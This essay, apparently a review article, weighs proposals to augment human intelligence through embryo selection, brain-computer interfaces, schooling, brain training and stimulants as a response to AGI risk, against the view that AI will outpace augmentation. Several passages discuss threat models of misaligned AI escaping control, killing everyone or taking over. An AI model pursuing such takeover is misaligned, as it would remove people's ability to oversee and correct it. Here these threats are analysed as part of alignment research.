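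Under the same assumptions, his own target is demanding. A method that adds 3 SDs brings someone to 7 SDs only if she would have been at least at 4 SDs without it. If 80 million randomly chosen people used the method, about 2,500 would reach 7 SDs.

His other main argument is that weak methods only look easier than strong ones. The hard part of augmentation, he thinks, is finding out which changes raise general intelligence rather than alertness or mood. Anyone who knew that could probably use the knowledge to produce larger gains. Embryo selection is his example of a weak method that does work, and the genetic data behind it would also support much larger changes. Most other weak methods don't lead to stronger ones. Taking more stimulants, for example, stops helping after a point. Small gains are also hard to detect, because they vary between people and practice alone raises IQ test scores.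 Inconvenience limits uptake too. Many adults don't get a good night's sleep, even though it is free and improves thinking.

Benson-Tilsen is not very confident in this argument. He says that one new weak method that demonstrably worked and could reach many people would come close to refuting it. He also concedes that weak methods for adults have an advantage over germline engineering, because researchers could use the early results themselves instead of waiting for a generation of children to grow up.

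The main weakness is his assumption that the benefit depends on the number of people at the very top. He believes that going from 130 to 160 does more for the world than going from 100 to 130, but admits he has no citation for this. If AI safety depends on a few deep insights, he is probably right to care most about the very top. But if it also depends on thousands of competent engineers, auditors and officials, a method that made all of them slightly better would be worth much more than he calculates.

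### Augmentation together with a halt to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI also want smarter people to work on alignment, but only if governments first stop the development of more powerful AI. They make the case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Supporters of this view think the alignment problem can be solved in principle, but that people cannot tell when they have solved it. Alchemists, for example, believed they were close to turning lead into gold. In most fields, people survive this sort of mistake and experiments eventually correct it. Supporters argue that the first serious mistake with a superintelligent machine could kill everyone, so researchers would have to get the answer right largely by reasoning, as Einstein did when he worked out general relativity decades before satellite clocks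 showed its effects.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, who would notice when they were rationalising and would no longer be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields. They call this enhancement modest, but it is modest only compared with von Neumann. If he was one in a billion, a step beyond him is close to Benson-Tilsen's 7 SDs.

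Raising IQ also might not produce people of this kind. Plenty of very intelligent people defend bad theories for decades, and their intelligence helps them do it. Choosing embryos by predicted IQ would select for speed and accuracy on test problems. It might also produce people who are better at criticising their own ideas, but Yudkowsky and Soares offer no evidence that it would.

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather have augmented humans solve alignment than AIs. An AI that could solve it would have to be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody would be able to check whether its proposal was safe. Augmented people would have much the same brains and emotions as everybody else, so Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned". Vinge considered the same evolutionary inheritance a reason for fear. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this, accepting that people could reasonably worry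 about a power grab. As safeguards, they propose starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution.

They say that augmentation is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development." In their view, even researchers much smarter than Einstein would probably fail if they had to race the AI companies. Many such researchers would be needed, and they would need years or decades. Narrow AI systems could play a limited part by speeding up biotechnology.

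Yudkowsky and Soares thus accept the first two premises but think governments must impose the delay. Benson-Tilsen also wants a pause, but he thinks there is probably enough time without one. Yudkowsky and Soares are less sure that augmentation will work. They say biotech researchers have told them of promising approaches, but they call the plan's success "very uncertain" and want governments to explore other plans as well. People who dislike human enhancement can still support their call for a halt, but they offer little support to anyone who favors enhancement and opposes a halt. Their agreement with Benson-Tilsen is also weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because he worked for years at the same small institute.

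### Keeping up by joining with machines

In another version of the argument, augmented people become part of the machine instead of solving alignment and then handing over to a safe one. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, argued for this in *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 LessWrong post. He thinks that AGI seems inevitable, that unaugmented humans will lose control soon after it arrives, and that any alignment would be unstable because the AI would keep changing. Even if humans kept control or alignment held, he doesn't trust people to use such power well, because awful people would have far more leverage. He concludes that there is no good outcome unless humans become superintelligent too.

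McCaleb described this as a race between upgrading people and losing control to AI. He guessed that it would take about 15 years to find a way to upgrade people, but that humans would stay in control for only about 6, with AGI arriving in three or four years and control lost two or three years later. He attached large error bars to most of these figures. Counting from 2023, people would lose control around 2029 and be upgraded around 2038, a gap of nine years that he proposed to close. He hoped that more funding and early AI could speed up work on brain-computer interfaces, and that AI research might slow down.

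Some readers thought even this was optimistic. One had started a doctorate in neuroscience to work on human enhancement, but left when he came to expect AGI sooner and substantial enhancement only in 50 to 75 years. He decided to work on delaying AGI instead, because he thought the same effort would delay AGI by more time than it would save in enhancement research. Another put the chance of an upgrade within about 15 years at essentially zero. He expected that even if a prototype already worked on chimpanzees, adapting it for humans and testing it on them would take that long.

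Elon Musk gave a similar purpose for Neuralink, his brain-implant company, when he presented its work in 2019. He said that people risked being left behind even by a benign AI, and that a fast enough connection to computers would let them go along with it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out "what a successful merge looks like". (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer and then hands over to the main software.)

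This goal is much harder to reach than Benson-Tilsen's or that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Their augmented researchers only need to design an AI that stays safe, and they could finish that before any AGI exists. After that, it would not matter if the machine was far cleverer than they were. People who merge with AI to keep control have to keep up with it for as long as it improves. They also need almost everyone to take part, since anyone who stays out is left behind, as Musk described. Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, replied to McCaleb that human-AI cyborgs could keep up for only weeks or months.

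A merger might also fail to preserve what it is meant to protect. McCaleb suggested that people could become "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a small brain structure that helps produce fear and other emotional reactions, so humans would supply some of the wants and the machine would do nearly all the thinking. By the earlier tests for separating augmentation from AI, this would be an AI with a person attached. The outcome could still be good if the person's wishes really controlled the system, but that would require first solving much of the alignment problem.

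### Who funds and organises the work

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps donors choose grants, is running a 2026 round called Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment. The money, an estimated $2–4 million, comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expects to announce its recommendations by the end of November 2026. Benson-Tilsen is one of the recommenders, although he cannot approve grants by himself. The fund's stated reason for the round is that enhancing intelligence gives humans a way to "keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically". This is closer to McCaleb's goal than to Benson-Tilsen's, so the same grant could appeal to people with quite different goals.

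Benson-Tilsen co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to promote genetic engineering of this kind. In June 2025 it held the first Reproductive Frontiers Summit at Lighthaven, a conference centre used as a base by the LessWrong community. About 100 people came, including scientists, investors and prospective parents, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). The geneticist George Church spoke by video. Several participants told Undark that a pseudonymous blogger who promotes race science also attended. Associations like this make the field politically toxic to many outsiders. The project scheduled a second summit for June 2026, with talks on embryo editing, genetic prediction and artificial wombs.

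Private investors have put in more money than the philanthropists, though officially for other purposes. Preventive, which researches embryo editing and says it aims to prevent disease, started in 2025 with $30 million from backers including Altman, his husband and Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Bootstrap Bio was more open about its interest in raising intelligence. Its founders wrote in 2023 that everyone's life might depend on whether "a few hundred engineers and mathematicians" could control AI. One of them told Mother Jones that the company had since closed for lack of funding. Investors' interest in embryo editing is therefore poor evidence that they accept the argument about AGI.

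Some customers seem to accept this view. Stephen Hsu, who co-founded an embryo-testing company, told the Wall Street Journal that some clients want to create smarter humans who will "make AI safe", The Daily Beast reported. In the Journal's account of parents paying up to $50,000 for genetic tests, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Benson-Tilsen called the technology "one of our best hopes". This is a milder claim than the one in the *Overview*, where he described smarter humans as "the only way forward".

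He also insists that the field as a whole must not exist for the sake of AGI. In the announcement of the 2026 summit, he wrote that reproductive genetics is for children and their families, and that society has no right to use them as instruments. He wants people who join because they fear AI to put the children's interests first. This limit is reasonable, but it makes his plan less certain. Parents who are free to choose may prefer health to intelligence, and a brilliant child may grow up to study music or work for an AI company.

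## The view that augmentation cannot keep pace with AI

Even if every one of those parents chose intelligence and every child went into AI safety, the first of those children would start work more than twenty years from now. Critics of the plan expect AGI sooner than that, or at least think the chance of that is too high to ignore. They conclude that people with ordinary brains will have to make the most important decisions about AGI, and that anyone planning for it should assume so.

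This assumption can make sense even for someone who is unsure when AGI will arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in fifty. Alignment work by today's researchers is useful in both cases, but embryos selected today matter only if AGI takes fifty years. A pound spent on embryos would therefore have to do at least twice as much good in the fifty-year case as a pound spent on alignment to be an equally good bet now.

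### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman argues briefly for this view in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), a reply to Jed McCaleb's proposal that people merge with AI. He grants that enhancement could help with alignment if enough people had it before AGI, but he doubts that they will. Genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect, so it matters only if AGI arrives late. Adults are hard to improve because much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development, for example through genes that are active then. A brain-computer interface might move information in and out of the brain faster, but Shulman thinks that people are limited by how fast they think, and that an AI trying to help will understand them well enough through speech.

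Shulman then considers a person who works closely with an AI after AGI arrives. Research keeps improving the AI, while her brain stays much the same. He expects that within a few weeks or months she will contribute so little that the pair is basically an AI system.

For example, suppose that the person and the AI contribute equally at first, and that the AI's contribution doubles every month. After six months the AI contributes 64 times as much as she does, and her share has fallen from half to about 1.5 per cent. After ten months it is below 0.1 per cent. An implant that doubled her contribution would delay this decline by one month, or by a year if the AI's contribution doubled only once a year. Shulman's "weeks or months" therefore depends on how fast AI improves after AGI, and he gives no calculation for it.

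The calculation also assumes that the AI can do the person's part of the work. Participants debated this in *SRG 4*, an online reading group's discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). One argued that a team of people with better and better AI had no upper limit on its intelligence and could keep AI under control. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed, but expected an AI on its own to have serious weaknesses that a person could make up for.

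Both could be right at different times. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* linked to an essay that divides the history of each field into three periods. In the first, people outperform AI. In the second, people working with AI outperform AI alone, and in the third, AI alone is best. During the middle period a person can be very valuable because she does the part the AI can't. Once the AI can do her part too, waiting for her slows it down, and a competitor that leaves people out will get more done. Shulman in effect expects the middle period to be short.

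He concludes that augmentation has to "add value mainly by making better initial decisions", such as how to align early AGI. To help, it would have to produce results before those decisions are made. Technology could also improve decisions without making people smarter. Shulman suggests that brain-computer interfaces might work as lie detectors, so that American and Chinese leaders could verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AGI treaty.

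### Why programs are easier to improve than brains

Shulman's argument relies on brains staying much the same while AI improves. Eliezer Yudkowsky had explained why this might happen in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). People have accumulated a great deal of knowledge, but the basic structure of the brain that does the learning has not changed. An AI, by contrast, could rewrite its own code, including the parts it uses to make improvements.

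Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If *k* is 0.9994, one split starts a chain that dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *k*), or about 1,700, splits. If *k* is 1.0006, the reaction keeps growing. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might have a similar threshold, so a slightly better AI could suddenly start improving much faster. Nobody knows what *k* would be for an AI, and his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the returns from investing intelligence in more intelligence as an open question.

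The length of each round also matters. At a *k* of 1.0006, Fermi's reactor needed about 1,200 generations of neutrons to double its output, which took two minutes because each generation lasted a tenth of a second. At 25 years a generation, 1,200 human generations would take 30,000 years. This isn't a forecast, because genetic enhancement could improve people by much more than 0.06 per cent per generation, but it could still progress more slowly than a process that makes a tiny gain every day.

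People could in principle go through the same cycle. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". A participant in *SRG 4* replaced "machine" with "person" throughout Good's argument, and another thought the result worked about as well. David Pearce argues for this in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He expects future "biohackers" to use narrow AI to improve human genes, in a loop that enhances both. But a genetically enhanced child has to grow up before she can work on the next generation, and the AI in Pearce's loop would have to remain narrow during that time.

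Brains are also hard to speed up, enlarge or copy. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky calculated that a machine could physically run a million times faster than a brain, the speed that Vinge had imagined. He suggested that if a promising AI attracted another $100 million, its developers might buy a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would make the AI a thousand times more intelligent, but noted that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can also run many copies, whereas every new doctor has to go through medical school.

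AI can outpace augmentation even without the sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky thought likely. If an AI took five years to improve from the level of an average researcher to beyond that of the best, a child born from an embryo selected at the start of that period would still be too young for school.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that genetic enhancement would take 35 to 45 years: five to ten to collect enough genetic data, ten for the practice to become common, and 20 to 25 for the children to grow up and start working. He therefore thought a significant effect on society was unlikely before the middle of this century. More money could speed up the data collection, and perhaps the uptake, but the children would take just as long to grow up. Gene therapy for adults would avoid the wait for children to mature, but it would have to reach a large number of brain cells and could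 only adjust a brain that had already formed.

He didn't think implants would offer a shortcut either. Sending data into the brain faster would be of little use unless the brain could also understand it faster. Understanding involves almost the whole brain, so an implant that improved it enough would itself have to be an AGI. If engineers could build that, they could run it outside the skull, and the surgery would be unnecessary.

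### Why Bostrom still expects enhancement to matter

Bostrom's claim is about whether AI or augmentation comes first. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he wrote that human-level AI was very likely if scientific progress continued, with superintelligence soon after, but that the timing was hard to predict. If human-level AI arrives well after 2050, enhanced people could be doing a growing share of the world's research by then.

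Bostrom also expects biological enhancement to be powerful eventually. Humans were the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation, but that is no reason to think they are as clever as a species can be. He thinks advanced genetic methods could make the average person smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Such people might be better at foreseeing the dangers of AI and designing it safely. They might also be able to build AGI if ordinary researchers could not, so he treats the feasibility of enhancement as a further reason to expect AGI.

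AI could overtake people even if enhancement came first. Enhanced scientists would probably speed up AI research along with everything else, and the main benefit would be having better people in charge when AGI arrived.

Neither Bostrom nor Shulman dismisses biological enhancement. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom 2014), they studied its feasibility, timescale and likely effects on society, and found that embryo selection alone might have a significant impact. Shulman doubts that it will come in time, but this would matter much less if he expected AGI in 2080.

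### Why starting with a working mind was no shortcut

Vinge expected augmentation to be easier because it starts with a working mind. Yudkowsky answered briefly in a 2006 draft of his chapter, predicting that it would be "easier to build a 747 from scratch, than to scale up an existing bird". In this analogy, starting with a working mind doesn't make the task easier, just as a bird's ability to fly doesn't help an engineer who wants it to carry four hundred passengers.

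The comparison is only an analogy, but there are better reasons to think Vinge was wrong. He assumed that AI researchers would have to work out what human intelligence is before they could build it. In the printed chapter, Yudkowsky argued that the better the hardware, the less its users need to understand. Natural selection, the extreme case, produced intelligence through enormous trial and error, with no understanding. Modern AI developers have similarly trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data without being able to explain much of what the networks do. Yudkowsky considered this dangerous because more computing power makes AI easier to build but doesn't obviously make it safe.

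Researchers who want to augment people can't rely on trial and error the way an engineer can, by testing many versions of a program and deleting the ones that fail. A failed experiment on a person may harm her permanently, and an experiment on an embryo takes decades to show its full results. Researchers therefore need a good understanding of the brain before they try a large change, and Vinge thought that this sort of requirement would hold back AI.

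Vinge was also thinking mainly of networks and interfaces, which have improved a great deal. But better software for searching, writing or programming usually makes the computer more capable as well as its user, so much of the progress Vinge hoped for in augmentation has also been progress in AI.

### Building aligned AI first

If AI is likely to come first, people could concentrate on aligning it and then ask it to develop augmentation for anyone who wants it. One of McCaleb's readers hoped that people would create AGI they could control, slow down AI progress, or both, and then use AI to work out how to upload human minds. Shulman also thinks brain emulation is a promising project for early AGI. Emulated people could run faster, copy themselves and keep enhancing their minds, so they could improve much more than people with implants. He is more cautious about pursuing emulation before AGI,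 because scientists who understood only some of the brain's algorithms might use them to build AGI before anybody could emulate a whole person.

In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky suggested deciding which of two technologies should come first by asking whether each would help people deal with the other. He thought "Friendly AI", his name for AI that doesn't want to harm people, would help them handle advanced nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would not help make AI friendly, so he wanted Friendly AI first. Friendly AI could also help develop augmentation, but Yudkowsky accepted that augmentation would help in return, because smarter people would find Friendly AI easier to build. Still, he wrote that augmentation was "not necessarily safer, or easier", and that if AI was naturally much easier, people might not be able to make augmentation come first.

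That last point depends on politics as well as biology. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that slowing a dangerous technology required majority support, and that stopping it usually required everyone to cooperate, which he considered impossible. He now wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen gives Yudkowsky's support as one of his reasons for favouring augmentation, but notes that this support assumes somebody has already delayed AGI. Yudkowsky's present position rests on his doubts about alignment, not on augmentation having become faster.

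The main objection to building aligned AI first is that it assumes ordinary researchers can solve alignment, which most people who want smarter researchers doubt. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* wrote that if AIs had found a way to add even 10 IQ points to alignment researchers' brains, "then we're already dead". On this view, an AI able to improve something as complicated as the brain would already be powerful enough to kill everyone. If it was aligned, the researchers would no longer need the extra IQ points to align it.

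This goes too far, because a narrow system might find useful genes without being able to take over anything. A more general AI might also help with the research while people still controlled it, but they would have to keep control long enough to benefit. If the AI designed a genetic change for embryos, its developers would have to wait about twenty years for the first adults who had it. Emulations would not need to grow up, which is one reason to prefer them for this plan.

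Even if AI is successfully aligned, some people who want augmentation might not be able to get it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, warns that whoever controls superintelligence might use it to take over, and treats this as a separate danger from AI itself taking over. A small group with that much power could enhance its own members and deny augmentation to everyone else.

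People who favor building aligned AI before augmenting humans can reply that augmentation would take decades, and nobody has ensured that AGI won't arrive sooner. If AGI is ten years away and nobody delays it, today's researchers will have to attempt alignment themselves, even if smarter people would have had a better chance.

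## What schooling, training and drugs add to intelligence

Today's alignment researchers have already been through years of intelligence augmentation at school and university. Schooling is the most widespread way of raising unaided ability, and the evidence for it is stronger than for any other method that doesn't involve genetic intervention or brain implants.

### What a year of schooling adds

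People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, but clever children also stay in education longer, so the raw difference doesn't show how much schooling raises scores. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies that used one of three methods to try to separate these effects. They converted 142 estimates from 42 datasets, covering about 616,000 people, into IQ points per added year of education.

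Some of the studies compare people who had similar test scores as children but later got different amounts of education. On average, each additional year was associated with a score 1.2 IQ points higher later in life. Comparing people with similar childhood scores removes most of the initial advantage of clever children, but it doesn't remove differences in ambition or family support, and a childhood test measures ability imperfectly.

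Other studies use changes in the law. In the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in some municipalities earlier than in others. Young men took an intelligence test when called up for military service, so two economists could compare those who had come under the new rule with those who had not. They estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year of school. The average across studies of this kind was 2.1. Pupils don't choose when a law changes, so their ability can't explain the gain. However, the result applies only to people who would otherwise have left school as early as possible, a group unlikely to include future mathematicians.

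The last group of studies uses school-entry cutoffs, which can put two children born a few weeks apart in different school years. Researchers estimate how fast scores rise with age within each school year, and count any extra jump between years as the effect of school. This gives 5.2 points, by far the largest figure. The method assumes that the age trend would have continued smoothly across the cutoff, which is hard to test. The children were about ten years old on average, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had followed them into adulthood. Many of the tests covered subjects that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the rest.

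The often-quoted range of "1 to 5 points" therefore combines answers to different questions. The lower end is the better guide to how much an extra year of education raises an adult's intelligence. It would also be a mistake to multiply the yearly gain, for example to get 60 points from twelve years at five points each, because nobody had rigorously tested whether the gains add up from year to year, and they probably shrink.

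The gains from schooling seem to last. In the studies that used childhood scores, the benefit of an added year of school fell from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83, while the studies of law changes found no significant decline. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that a longer education may lead to more complex work, which keeps the skills in use. By contrast, the effects of special programmes such as preschool on test scores have tended to fade by early adulthood.

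### Later estimates

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) later lowered the estimate for higher education from about 1 point per year to 0.4, with somewhat more of the benefit in the first two years. At that rate, a three-year degree adds little more than one point. The paper used data on British people born in 1970, which Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had also used, and corrected for two problems. One was chance error in the childhood scores. Suppose that two ten-year-olds both score 110, but one was unlucky on the day and would usually score 115, while the other was lucky and would usually score 105. The child who usually scores 115 is more likely to go to university and to do well on a test at 34. A study that treats them as equals at ten will attribute the whole difference in their adult scores to university.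 The other problem was the adult test, a short numeracy quiz on which many people got full marks, so it could not measure further gains.

*Schooling and adult cognitive skills* (Cappellari, Checchi and Ovidi, 2026), however, studied school reforms in 21 European countries and found that an extra year raised adults' numeracy and literacy by 0.2 to 0.25 SDs, equivalent to 3 to nearly 4 points on an IQ scale. Completing college had about twice the effect of an average added year. These gains are consistent with a much smaller gain in intelligence, because schools teach numeracy and literacy directly. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants linked to longer schooling, which people inherit by chance, to estimate that each year raises intelligence by 0.16 SDs, or 2.4 points. This estimate could be wrong if the same variants also affect the brain directly.

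All these studies measure how long people spent in education. Better teaching, perhaps with AI tutors, might add more per year.

### General intelligence or particular skills

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern general intelligence, or *g*. A year of school could raise *g*, and with it performance on almost any mental task, or it might improve only a few skills that IQ tests measure, such as vocabulary. The difference matters for anyone who hopes more education will improve alignment research, because alignment is an unsolved problem and no school teaches the skills to solve it.

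*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) examined 1,091 Scots born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11. At about 70 they took ten tests of memory, reasoning and mental speed. The study compared three statistical models, in which education raised the scores only through general cognitive ability (*g*), through both *g* and some particular skills, or through particular skills alone. The last model fitted best. In it, education had its strongest link with a test of remembering stories, and the model did not need a link with three of the tests, including one of repeating digits backwards.

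These results come from only one group of people, and nobody assigned them to longer or shorter schooling. All three models fit the data well, and in one check the best model fit only slightly better than the mixed one. The larger meta-analysis couldn't settle the question because most of its studies reported scores on separate tests and did not estimate *g*. It did find gains on tests of both reasoning and knowledge. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* offers a reason to expect this: school makes heavier demands on memory and reasoning than most of what a teenager would otherwise be doing.

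Brain scans have not supported the idea that schooling raises general intelligence. In 1972 Britain raised the school leaving age from 15 to 16. Several decades later, Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, compared scans of people born just before and just after the cutoff. They found no difference in the brain's overall volume, surface area or thickness, or in any of the regions they checked. Their volunteers were healthier and better off than average, and only about 10 per cent of them would have left at 15 under the old law, which makes an effect harder to detect. A year of school could also change the brain in ways that scans can't detect.

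### The long rise in test scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century. IQs alone don't show this rise because test makers periodically reset the average to 100. The political scientist James Flynn documented the rise in many countries in the 1980s, and psychologists now call it the Flynn effect.

Three points a decade comes to 30 in a century, enough to count as strong augmentation. At that rate, the average person of 1920 would score about 70 today, low enough for a doctor to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability, but hardly anyone believes that the average person then was so impaired. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. Flynn used the example of asking what a dog and a rabbit have in common. A modern child says that both are mammals, which earns full marks,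 whereas a farmer's child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The farmer's child's answer reflects less practice at sorting the world into categories, not stupidity. So a good part of the rise probably reflects a change in habits of thought, and the rest a real improvement in health, nutrition and schooling, though nobody has convincingly shown how much each contributed.

In several rich countries the rise has stopped or reversed. Norwegian conscripts' scores peaked among men born in the mid-1970s and then fell. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that the same rise and fall appears among brothers within the same families. Changes in which families have children or in who lives in Norway can't explain that, so the cause must be environmental, though it isn't clear which part of the environment is responsible.

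Two environmental causes of low scores are much better understood, and one is iodine deficiency. The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that a fetus's brain needs to develop, and people in regions with little iodine in the soil often get too little. American companies began adding iodine, which is cheap, to salt in 1924. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil compared men born before and after then, using the records of army recruits in the Second World War. They estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. The average gain across the country was nearly 4 points, about as much as the Flynn effect adds in a decade. The estimate is indirect because the economists didn't have the recruits' test scores and inferred them from who went into the Air Forces, which took more of the high scorers.

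Lead damages the developing brain. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children from seven long-running studies. Children with 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about 4 IQ points lower than children with 2.4, after the researchers allowed for differences in home environment and mothers' IQs. Going from 10 to 30 lowered scores by only another 3 points, so the first few micrograms did the most harm. Removing lead from petrol and paint therefore helped a very large number of children, including many with no obvious symptoms. However, a country can remove this lead only once, and doing so adds nothing for a child who was never exposed.

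### Why brain training doesn't spread

Schooling takes years, and better health in infancy comes too late for anyone older, so it would be much more convenient if adults could become more intelligent by practising for half an hour a day. The best-known exercise is dual n-back. Squares light up on a grid while a voice reads out letters, and the player presses a key whenever the square or the letter matches the one from *n* steps earlier. As the player improves, *n* goes up. The exercise trains working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People with good working memory also tend to reason well, so researchers hoped that training working memory would also improve reasoning.

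People who practise dual n-back get better at it, but the gains from training shrink on less similar tasks. A meta-analysis of 87 studies, described in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, found that training raised performance by about 0.8 SDs on the practised tasks and close copies of them. The gain was about 0.3 SDs on other tests of working memory and less than 0.1 SDs on reasoning, reading and arithmetic. Some trials found even less. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, people who had trained for six weeks did no better on other working-memory tests or on reasoning tests than people who had done a different exercise or none.

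Much of the earlier optimism came from weak comparisons. People who know they have had brain training may try harder on the second test than people who were given nothing to do between tests. A good trial therefore gives the comparison group an equally engaging activity, known as an active control. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, found that the apparent benefits of chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training shrank as the quality of the experiments improved.

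Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, pooled 14 meta-analyses covering nearly 22,000 people. They found near transfer, to tasks much like the practised one. Far transfer, to tasks only loosely related to it, averaged 0.12 SDs, or just under 2 IQ points, before any corrections. The average fell to zero once they kept only trials with active controls and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

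A group of 48 training researchers had argued that every type of training is different, so a poor average is weak evidence about any one type. Gobet and Sala replied that if some types worked and others failed, the results should vary more than chance would produce, and they found almost no such variation. Their reply is strong for methods that researchers have tested many times, but weaker for chess, where Gobet and Sala had only three samples with an active control.

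An experiment from around 1980 helps to explain the pattern. A student practised remembering strings of digits for more than 200 hours, and the number he could recall rose from about 7 to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for a mile. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could recall only about six. He had learned a technique that worked for digits, but his working memory was no larger.

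Such tricks can still be useful. In 2011 a small group surveyed 46 ways of amplifying intelligence, hoping that researchers who made themselves smarter could then find better methods. According to *Intelligence Amplification Map* (Anders, 2021), only memorising techniques, such as imagining each item at a different point along a familiar route, looked likely both to work and to have a notable effect. The survey was shallow and involved little testing, but the later trials have given no reason to add brain training to its short list. Memorising techniques can help a medical student a lot, but they will be much less help to a researcher working on a question nobody has answered.

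### Stimulants

Students and office workers sometimes take prescription stimulants to try to work better, usually modafinil, methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine. Doctors prescribe the first for narcolepsy and the other two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled placebo-controlled trials in healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. Modafinil improved performance on cognitive tests by an average of 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21, while dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale these would be gains of about 2 and 3 points, but the trials tested abilities such as recall and attention rather than IQ. The effect also ends when the drug wears off.

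These modest benefits depend on the task. Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate improved recall and sustained attention. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, found some effect on memory but no significant effect on attention or on planning and self-control. The best-supported benefit is remembering something after a delay, which is useful when studying for an exam.

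Most of these tests are also simpler than research. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a harder one, the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Suppose that the bag holds 10 kilograms. One item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth £66, and two others weigh 5 kilograms each and are worth £50 each. The obvious approach is to start with the item worth most per kilogram, which is the first, but then nothing else fits. The right answer is to take the other two, for £100. With a dozen items, there are thousands of combinations, so a person needs some sort of system.

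Forty adults aged 18 to 35 tried eight such problems, twice each, in four sessions at least a week apart. They took a placebo in one session and a single dose of a different drug in each of the other three, without knowing which was which. They solved about half the problems, and the drugs did not change that share significantly. But on the drugs, the items they put in the bag were worth slightly less overall. They also worked harder on the drugs, though modafinil by itself did not raise effort significantly. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones with the placebo. With all three drugs, each move of an item into or out of the bag added less value than on the placebo, apparently because people were choosing more at random.

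People who made better-than-average moves on the placebo tended to make worse-than-average ones on the drugs, and vice versa. If this holds up, it weakens the case for giving stimulants to the best researchers, since they would have the most to lose. Forty people are too few to be confident about who gains and who loses, and results from a single dose are weak evidence about regular use. The trial also doesn't rule out benefits at work, since someone who has to check 500 invoices may benefit from more effort even if she doesn't think any better.

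### Stimulation from outside the skull

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, which makes the brain cells underneath more excitable. Companies sell the devices to the public, and some people build their own. The results for healthy people are mixed, and improving one ability can impair another. In a 2013 experiment described in *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*, stimulating one area of the brain helped people learn a new number system but made their use of it less automatic. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects.

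Roi Cohen Kadosh, who worked on that experiment, and his colleagues published a more encouraging trial in 2025. For five days, 72 young adults practised arithmetic while receiving either a randomly varying current or a sham treatment. Stimulation at the front of the brain helped people whose frontal and parietal regions were only weakly connected, a pattern that usually goes with slower learning. Those with strong connections learned well without it. Each group had about 24 people, so the trial needs repeating. The result would be useful for schools if it held up, though the participants learned to calculate faster, which isn't the same as becoming more intelligent.

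### A shift of three points

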